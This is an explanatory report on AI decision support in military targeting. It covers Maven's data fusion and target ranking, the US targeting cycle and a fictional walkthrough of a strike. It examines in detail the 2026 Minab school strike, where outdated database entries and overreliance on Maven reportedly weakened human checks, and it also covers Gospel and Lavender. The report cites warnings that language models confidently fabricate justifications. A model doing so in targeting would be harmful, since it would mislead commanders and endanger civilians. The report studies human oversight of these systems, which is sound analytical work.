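# Reliability, transparency and human oversight of AI interpretation in military decision-making

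## What does military AI interpret, and for whom?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give military staff assessments, rankings or recommended actions. An assessment is a statement about the world on which a commander may act, for example that a building is a naval facility or that an armoured brigade will move tonight. Recipients include intelligence analysts, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who authorises a strike. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, whereas a decision support system only gives advice and a person still has to approve the attack.

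Armed forces have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Specialists wrote the rules for these early systems by hand, and the same input always gave the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which an officer could check with a pocket calculator. Newer systems instead learn from large numbers of examples, and their behaviour follows statistical patterns that nobody wrote down. Nadibaidze and colleagues also object to the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, while they think that in many cases the software diminishes the human role.

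### Four kinds of output

"Military AI" covers products with little in common, and Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. Decision support systems produce roughly four types of output.

The simplest kind of interpretation is object detection, in which a computer-vision model marks and labels shapes in satellite pictures or drone video. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. It puts a yellow box around the object on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The claim is narrow (this patch of pixels is a truck), and an analyst can look at the same patch and disagree.

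Data fusion combines such detections with radar returns, intercepted communications, documents and other sources in a single picture, usually a map. Wood and colleagues describe one commercial product, MetaConstellation, that takes in satellite images, acoustic detector data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Fusion depends on a person or software making judgments about identity, such as whether the truck in an image and the telephone in an intercept belong to the same unit.

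Ranking puts targets or courses of action in order. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use Maven to generate target lists by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank the targets by strategic importance. Sensors cannot measure strategic importance, so a ranking always reflects somebody's view of what the war is about. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which reportedly proposed buildings and people as targets in Gaza, are also ranking systems.

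Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also summarise information and answer questions in ordinary language. An analyst can ask what has changed near a bridge since Tuesday and get a paragraph back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

Across all of these, CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about what people will do. There are no accurate models of what people will do, and little directly observed data. More computing cannot remove the uncertainty in a question like "what will the enemy do?", but both kinds of prediction may look the same on screen.

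### The targeting cycle

These outputs feed into the targeting cycle, in which a military finds and describes a possible target, checks and approves it, strikes it, and judges the result. US doctrine divides the cycle into six phases (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). AI can now be used in all six, most heavily in the second and third.

| Phase | What people do | Where AI can enter | Who approves |
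|---|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The commander states what the operation should achieve | Language models summarise background and help draft plans | The commander |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts find, describe, check and rank possible targets | Detection, fusion, ranked target lists | Analysts confirm labels; the commander or a delegate approves the list |
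| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Ranked strike options, damage estimates | Weapons specialists and lawyers review the options |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander authorises attacks and assigns units | Briefings, comparisons of options | The commander |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The assigned unit plans and carries out the strike | Orders sent through the platform, labelled live video | The unit's own commander or crew |
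| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge what the strike achieved | Review of damage reports, new target lists | Analysts accept the result; the commander decides whether to strike again |

The phases overlap in practice, and software speeds up the move from one to the next. Klare describes Maven reviewing damage reports after an attack and producing a new target list within minutes, which begins the next cycle.

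Target vetting, in the second phase, is the most direct check on whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Validation then examines whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the order of work as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. A target can pass validation and still rest on a mistake, because a lawyer who reads an incorrect description in the file, such as "naval storage facility", will reason correctly from a false premise. Such mistakes should be caught during vetting.

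The US Department of Defense added vetting to its written doctrine fairly late, by including a discussion of it in the section on target development in an earlier revision of the same publication. Listing vetting as a step in a sequence is also weaker than requiring it for every target. The doctrine separates planned targets from targets of opportunity, which turn up after staff have drawn up the lists. Any vetting has to be very quick if the target is a vehicle that may drive away in ten minutes.

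### Maven, from drone video to language models

Project Maven began in 2017 with a much smaller job, sorting drone video with computer vision. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now often called the Department of War in official statements) set it up because US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed more than analysts could watch. Some cameras recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place.

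CSIS distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the wider programme, and its products include models that recognise targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that Palantir built, and it draws on those models and many other feeds. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, a figure CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. In one interface, a user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates for the strike.

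The language model came in late 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. It works through Palantir software that lets staff question documents they have uploaded, use interactive assistants, and build their own functions on top of the model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Used this way, a language model makes claims about what many objects mean together, whereas a vision model only identifies objects in a picture.

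Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, an increase spurred by the war in Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Joint Staff, parts of the intelligence community and NATO allies use it too. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which is a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. Maven was a tool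 for specialists in drone video in 2017, but it now serves a large number of staff officers, many of whom presumably have no training in image analysis.

The underlying model has also changed. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to remove Claude. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX,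 to put their models on classified networks.

In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael named no single successor. The policy is to have several models available. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In early October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether. Going by public information as of December 2026, Maven's language layer is best described as a mix of commercial models that includes OpenAI's and xAI's.

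The swap can affect reliability. Two language models given the same reports can write different summaries, with different omissions. An analyst who had learned over a year where Claude tended to go wrong has to start again with its replacement, even though the map and menus may look much the same as before.

Ukraine has its own counterpart in Delta, which puts drone video, satellite imagery and reports from units on one shared digital map. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, offered Ukraine a narrower tool built on what the company says are 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media. The tool assesses who a person is, and Wood and colleagues call its overall reliability unclear.

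### What armed forces hope to gain

The case for these systems starts with the amount of imagery to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. If software doesn't review the imagery first, often no one will review it at all. Software can count vehicles overnight and leave people to examine the few places where the count has changed.

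A related complaint is about tedious manual work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and about 3 percent analysing it. They moved between machines with incompatible formats and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has described people copying detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that the platform replaces "six, eight, ten" systems. Copying by hand also introduces errors, so reducing it should improve accuracy as well as speed.

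Commanders want speed because a force that finds and strikes targets faster than its opponent can move or repair them has a large advantage. US officials credit Maven with much of the pace of the air campaign against Iran. Stanley now wants to apply the same methods to logistics, where the Pentagon has repeatedly underestimated how long wars would last.

AI could also help commanders protect civilians, which Nadibaidze and colleagues list among the potential benefits. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, all of which depend on information. A commander who can see where civilians are on the same map, and compare the harm each weapon would do to them, could choose a smaller bomb, a different hour or no strike. Software might also notice a playground that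 a tired analyst missed.

The argument is sound if the information on the map is right and commanders use at least some of the saved effort to protect civilians, rather than using it all on more targets. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it presents evidence only on speed and staffing and does not compare error rates before and after.

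### One target, from raw data to approval

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a future system of this kind might work, from intercepted calls and satellite images to a ranked list and a decision. The following example uses a similar workflow, with a fictional target: a cold store near the docks of an invented port town. People and software make at least ten judgments before a commander sees the target.

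1. **Where to look.** Collection managers point satellites and drones at the port because an earlier report mentioned missiles there. They leave the hills to the east uncovered.
2. **What the shape is.** A vision model boxes a long vehicle under a tarpaulin and labels it a missile launcher, with a score of 0.83. Developers chose the possible labels years ago, and "refrigerated lorry under repair" is not one of them.
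3. **What score is high enough.** An engineer set the display threshold at 0.7. At 0.85 the analyst would have seen an empty yard.
4. **Whether the label is right.** The analyst clicks to confirm it. She has the same image as the model, and forty more boxes waiting.
5. **What belongs together.** Fusion software attaches an intercepted phone call to the vehicle, because the phone was within 300 metres of it. The caller had said that the delivery would come tonight.
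6. **What the building is.** A database entry, eight years old, describes the cold store as naval storage. An out-of-date record also figures in the preliminary US account of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.
7. **What to leave out.** A language model condenses eleven reports into five lines. Two of the eleven describe fishermen queuing for ice before dawn. The summary mentions "some civilian activity".
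8. **How much it matters.** The ranking gives heavy weight to missile launchers, so the cold store comes third out of sixty targets.
9. **How many civilians would die.** The estimate assumes that a storage building is empty at night.
10. **Which options to show.** Nine combinations of aircraft and weapon would work. The screen lists three, the quickest first.

The commander now sees a marker on a map, the words "missile launcher, 83%", a rank, five lines of text, a low casualty estimate and three options. The commander alone decides whether to strike. The building may still be full of fishermen, even though nobody in the chain has lied or been especially careless.

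Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that gives the commander more information than this one. Each entry on its list includes confidence levels, sourcing and an estimate of civilian harm. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a new plan and shows that the only bomb now available has a larger blast radius. A commander with that display is in a much stronger position, but most of the ten judgments would still have been made before the commander saw it.

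Human staffs have always decided what reaches the general's desk, and they too rely on old maps and drop inconvenient reports. This is a good reason to compare AI systems with real staffs, not ideal ones. But a general can call in the officer who wrote a five-line summary and ask what was in the six pages left out. It is an important open question whether a commander can get an equally useful answer from the software.

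### Where the worries lie

Most of the complaints critics make about these systems reduce to three. The most basic is that algorithms gain power over interpretation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and the cold store is a small example. A person who may only accept or reject what is on the list has no say over what is missing from it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, makes this worse. The analyst shows this bias if she confirms the launcher mainly because the box is already there.

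Another worry is that people can no longer see what a decision is based on. To question the assessment of the cold store, the commander would need its provenance, meaning the record of which sources it came from, how old they are and how software or people processed them. That record would reveal the eight-year-old database entry. The commander would also need to know how reliable the "83%" is. In a well-calibrated system, stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so claims given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. A vision model's raw score may not be calibrated, and the commander couldn't tell from the number on the screen.

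The last concern is that speed leaves too little time for scrutiny. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who told a newspaper that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Amaral fears the loss of what is usually called meaningful human control, in which the people involved have enough information, time, understanding and authority to change the outcome, rather than just sign off on it. The Pentagon says that people review the targets, and nobody has shown that this formal step is skipped. The dispute is over what the review consists of. Cukor's 97 percent is compatible with either careful or cursory review, because an analyst who no longer spends the day gathering data could use the hours to check one target properly or to get through thirty more.

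## What went wrong at the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press found that teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to come and fetch their children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). One father collected his ten-year-old son, went to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

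US planners believed they were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The building had once belonged to that base but had been a school for about a decade. Much as in the invented cold store example, a wrong description entered the process early, and the people who later approved the strike relied on it.

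### The dead

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, requires independent sources before adding a death to its minimum figure. It has identified 157 people by name.

| Who counted | Dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026, in Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
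| Iranian state media soon after the strike, in Associated Press | 168 | None given |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

US news reports often give a higher death toll than Airwars does. *Pentagon Report* (The Intercept, 2026) gives at least 175, and *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives about 180. Some of these figures may count 14 adults twice, by adding them to a total of 168 that already included them, since the prosecutor presented 156 as the corrected version of 168. The school had boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

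### An inquiry that nobody has published

Within two weeks, officials were telling reporters that the United States was responsible. The New York Times, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion, and that investigators did not yet fully understand how outdated data had got to Central Command, which ran the campaign. A general from outside Central Command then carried out a formal investigation and submitted a first version of it in April. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the process was "coming to an end".

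Cooper has since testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which is about as close as the military has come to publicly accepting responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, relaying Bloomberg). By contrast, after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its operation in less than a month.

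The military also skipped a routine review. Damage assessment after a strike normally has three stages, and analysts finished the first two within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence across the Pentagon, reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official responded that the independent investigation had replaced it. That explanation has some merit, because the DIA runs the database that contained the error and would have been examining its own work. But the sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not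 learn from them.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports that the United Nations went further and found that the strike likely meets the legal definition of a war crime.

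The official report is not public, so what is publicly known about the causes comes mostly from unnamed officials. The most detailed newspaper investigations, by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, also rely on them. The accounts agree well on the database error but much less on the AI.

### A school inside a naval compound

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the Guard base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Washington Post (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible by 2017. A commercial image from 2018, examined by Bloomberg, shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

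If the reported dates are right, the US probably had a photograph of the school on file with an outdated description attached, although the usual summary is that it relied on old pictures. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites the New York Times as putting the age of the imagery at seven years. That would date it to 2019, when the pitch and the playground were already there. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years. An analyst who opens a file headed "naval facility" already has an explanation for a walled yard before looking at it closely.

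Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, says that the changes were subtle and that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. But Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept that initial imagery is only a start, and called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine.

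Searching for the location online would have been easier than comparing images, and would probably have turned up the school in minutes. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Air Force Times. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have taken the target off the list once they identified it as a school. So a check at this point would very likely have prevented the strike, provided that somebody looked into what the building was now and not just whether it was still standing.

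### The note from 2019

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, the Los Angeles Times found. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and commanders never got the information. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link, according to The Decoder's account of that report. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that the information did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies, and the people who developed the target did not know.

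Senator Tim Kaine reads the episode differently. In a July letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) wrote that officials had not heeded the analyst's concerns and asked for an analysis of why they were "ignored". Press accounts suggest, however, that nobody with power over the target list received the warning. The remedy depends on which account is right. If a superior read the note and dismissed it, the Pentagon has a problem of judgment or discipline. If the note sat in a separate system, the analyst did the job properly but the organisation had no means of using the result. Kaine's first question to Hegseth was what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a doubt about a target. The answer, which he requested by 14 August, would help settle what happened.

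The letter also says that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. The Los Angeles Times likewise found that staff had reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. But reviewers validating a target take its description as given, so repeated reviews could make an entry look thoroughly tested without adding new evidence about the building.

Linking the two systems might not have been enough to prevent the strike, even though the government had the correct information seven years earlier. A person would still have had to read the analyst's note in a queue and change the entry. If the link had also put an automatic hold on any target an analyst had disputed, the note would almost certainly have stopped the strike. A plain data feed would have been less likely to stop it, and the odds would have depended on how many other notes were waiting.

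### The database and its late replacement

The authoritative database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA runs it and has been building an automated successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before Project Maven existed, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

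It is less clear that MARS would have saved the school. A faster database is only as accurate as its sources, and nobody has reported whether MARS was meant to use the 2019 tool as a source. Automation could in principle have checked the entry against newer imagery or public maps without a person prompting it, but it is uncertain whether MARS would have done this by February 2026, even if it had been on schedule.

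MIDB carried warnings that some of its intelligence was old, but Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed them. *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), a summary of an earlier CNN report, says officers received messages that intelligence about targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts had been unable to update everything in time. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

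Target vetting is optional in US doctrine, and it remains unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. But a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command may have skipped it anyway, or it may have done a lighter check that some officers regard as vetting and others don't. Albergotti describes reviewers usually looking at each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, after which they can send anything odd for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. That comparison would have been the right tool for catching this mistake, but reviewers request it only if they have already noticed something odd.

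This looks like the best point at which someone could have stopped the strike. The commanders needed only to act on a message saying that they did not know what the building was, even if nobody had told them it was a school. Since a building, unlike a mobile launcher, stays in place, they could have left it for a later day while analysts looked again. The military argument against waiting is that striking a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz may be most useful on the first morning, before ships and crews disperse. That is a fair reason to strike the piers quickly, but a weaker reason to hurry over a building that nobody had checked in years.

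A new review might still have failed, since earlier reviews of the same building had changed nothing. If a large share of the Iranian targets carried warnings that their information was old, as the reports suggest, officers may have stopped taking those warnings seriously. But Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, it was hard to find people to do it.

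### From ten people to one

The military used to have staff assigned to look for civilians in places like this. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for detailed mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, a ProPublica investigation (Allam, 2026), reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Erfan, Bloomberg's September investigation found that the number of staff working to reduce civilian harm fell by about 90 percent across the Pentagon, to fewer than 20 people, and from ten to one at Central Command. It also found that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

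A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing followed naturally from these cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts removed people who might have asked the right question, but even the old team of ten might have struggled with the volume. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which would have been over 100 for each team member.

The no-strike list, the Pentagon's list of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques, is probably the stronger argument. Staff can compile it years ahead and compare it with a target list in seconds. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered, was updating the list until Hegseth cut the office back. Bryant, who worked there, says everyone knew the list was out of date. Bryant has an interest in defending the office, but the remark is also slight evidence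 against blaming the cuts alone, because the list was already out of date before them. Nobody can say whether the update would have reached Minab by February 2026 if the work had continued. If it had, the school's name on the list would have contradicted the entry in MIDB, and somebody would have had to resolve the conflict.

### What staff expected of Maven

Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected the AI-enabled Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan, who takes this account from Bloomberg, adds that Maven had cut the work of building and vetting proposed target lists from hours of staff time to minutes.

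If the report is right, the staff made an error of omission, which means failing to act because a system raised no warning. Such errors are hard for the people making them to notice, because a file that is missing a warning looks the same as one with no problems, whereas an analyst can at least see a wrong label and disagree with it. An officer who believes that the software checks dates will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the dates are fine.

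Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is well founded, because the DIA maintains the databases, and a firm that builds a display for them did not decide that a school was a naval facility. Its statement about identifying deficiencies is more revealing, because some users apparently thought Maven was doing this. Either Palantir or the Pentagon could have told them in training that it did not, but what the training said about this is not public.

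The two main leaks also give different accounts of the warnings, and the public reports don't settle how they fit together. CNN's sources describe warnings in the databases that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's describe staff who were relying on Maven to raise a warning. Both accounts could be true if senior officers saw the warnings and overrode them, while staff further down worked in Maven and saw none. The databases may also have contained age warnings that Maven did not show its users. In that case, a simple change to the display might have helped more than even a very capable model.

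A working flag for stale data would have alerted more people to the problem while they were using the file. It would not have forced anyone to act, though, and the commanders who bypassed other warnings could have ignored this one too.

### Was the AI to blame?

In March, officials mostly did not blame AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists years before a war. The base at Minab would have been a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, probably from a list that Central Command has kept for decades and that military lawyers examine. In this account, AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to human error.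 Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software can take in far more imagery and public information than a human team can.

Other sources gave Maven a larger role in the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relayed the claim that Maven adopted the wrong classification, which entered an automated process without verification. Klare wrote that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list, but called AI's role in the strike unclear. An AI-generated list is hard to reconcile with the one staff had compiled over decades, though the software could plausibly have drawn its candidates from that older list. Defense One (2026) argued that Maven lets the process run faster than people can validate its steps.

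In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased inquiry had named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline for this finding, "Pentagon Blames AI", is stronger than the article supports. The Pentagon itself says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a later Bloomberg report.

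Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different things when they blame AI. There is no public evidence that a model classified the school as a naval base. The March sources and the September report agree that people made that classification long before Maven. Central Command used Maven so widely that it probably carried the error forward, but a printed list would have done the same. The serious allegation is that people checked less than they would have without the software, either because they trusted it to catch problems or because it let them prepare so many targets so quickly. Albergotti's sources don't refute this, because they were explaining where the wrong label came from, and they spoke in March, before the investigating general had submitted anything. Even Albergotti reports a worry that reviewers will not keep up with the targets AI compiles.

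The Pentagon's statement does not refute it either. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the language model then inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A system can do that without "selecting" anything in the Pentagon's sense. A human may well have selected every target in Iran, but we would still know little about how long that person spent on this one.

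Bloomberg's account of how staff relied on Maven deserves more weight than the March accounts, because its sources took part in the inquiry. A published report would deserve more weight still. "Some personnel" could mean two people or a whole targeting cell, so outsiders cannot tell how many staff expected Maven to catch the error, and they cannot see what the investigators concluded from it.

Several facts would settle most of the argument, and none of them is public:

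- **How the building came up.** House Democrats asked in a letter of 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to discuss AI with The Washington Post. Maven may have proposed the site, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that planners had already chosen.
- **Whether a vision model examined it.** Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had requested a computer-vision review. A model that examined recent images and found nothing would be evidence against the AI, whereas a model that nobody ran would not.
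- **What a language model did with the file.** Claude could summarise documents inside Maven at the time. No report says whether staff used it on the Minab entry, or whether a summary dropped the date of the intelligence.
- **What the approving officer saw.** The age of the data may have been on the screen, a few clicks away or missing.

The number of missiles is uncertain. Airwars says at least two hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that three hit the compound, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

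My own reading aside, the public record supports a modest statement.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Erfan quotes Palantir describing the new functions as a way to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The military has also brought more open-source information into targeting and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

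Erfan treats the upgrade as a quiet admission that the software had been lacking. That is a little unfair, because companies often add a safeguard after an accident they did not cause, and it would be bad if fear of looking guilty stopped them. But the upgrade shows that such a check was technically feasible within about seven months of the strike. It also moves Palantir closer to the task it said was not its responsibility.

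Adding open sources is the change most likely to have saved the school. A system that compared the Minab entry with public maps and listings would have had a good chance of finding a school where the file listed a naval facility. It would be less likely to catch errors at rural sites with no website, or where the public map is also wrong. No published test measures how often the new flags are right or how many false alarms they produce. If Maven flags half the targets on a list, officers in a hurry may treat the flags as they treated the database warnings. With very few flags, they may trust an unflagged target more than they did in February, and although they would have better reason to, they would not know how much better.

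The authoritative databases are still a problem. Maven can flag an entry as doubtful but cannot correct it on its own, so a person has to change the record. Until that happens, a planner who reaches the same entry by another route will find the old description. Similarly, the analyst's 2019 note was correct and on file, but not in the system that mattered.

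## Who decides how the evidence is read?

The analyst who doubted the Minab entry in 2019 could write a note, but other people controlled the description that planners read. Critics of military AI call this kind of control interpretive power, the ability to settle what evidence means before anyone acts on it. They argue that AI concentrates this power in fewer people. Hundreds of analysts used to make such judgments separately, but now a small group makes many of them once, when it designs and configures a model, and those judgments affect everyone who uses it.

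Supporters and critics of this largely agree that it happens. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that power "increasingly derives from the capacity to structure choice" and wants the United States to get better at it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is far more worried and warns that involving a human only at the end of the process gives the mere appearance of control.

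Most of the evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza, and most of that from soldiers who spoke anonymously. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the Israeli military used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical sites as targets, while Lavender suggests people. According to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for targets such as tunnels and rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". One tool searched years of satellite images for small changes that might indicate a buried launcher, which cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff,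 said that before Gospel, analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day.

Abraham (2024) made Lavender public in April 2024, reporting in *‘Lavender’* that the army had used the software to mark people in Gaza as potential targets. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that it gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

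The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. They told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) add that neither tool can generate targets on its own. The IDF had earlier said on their website that they used Habsora to "produce targets at a fast pace", according to a Guardian report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

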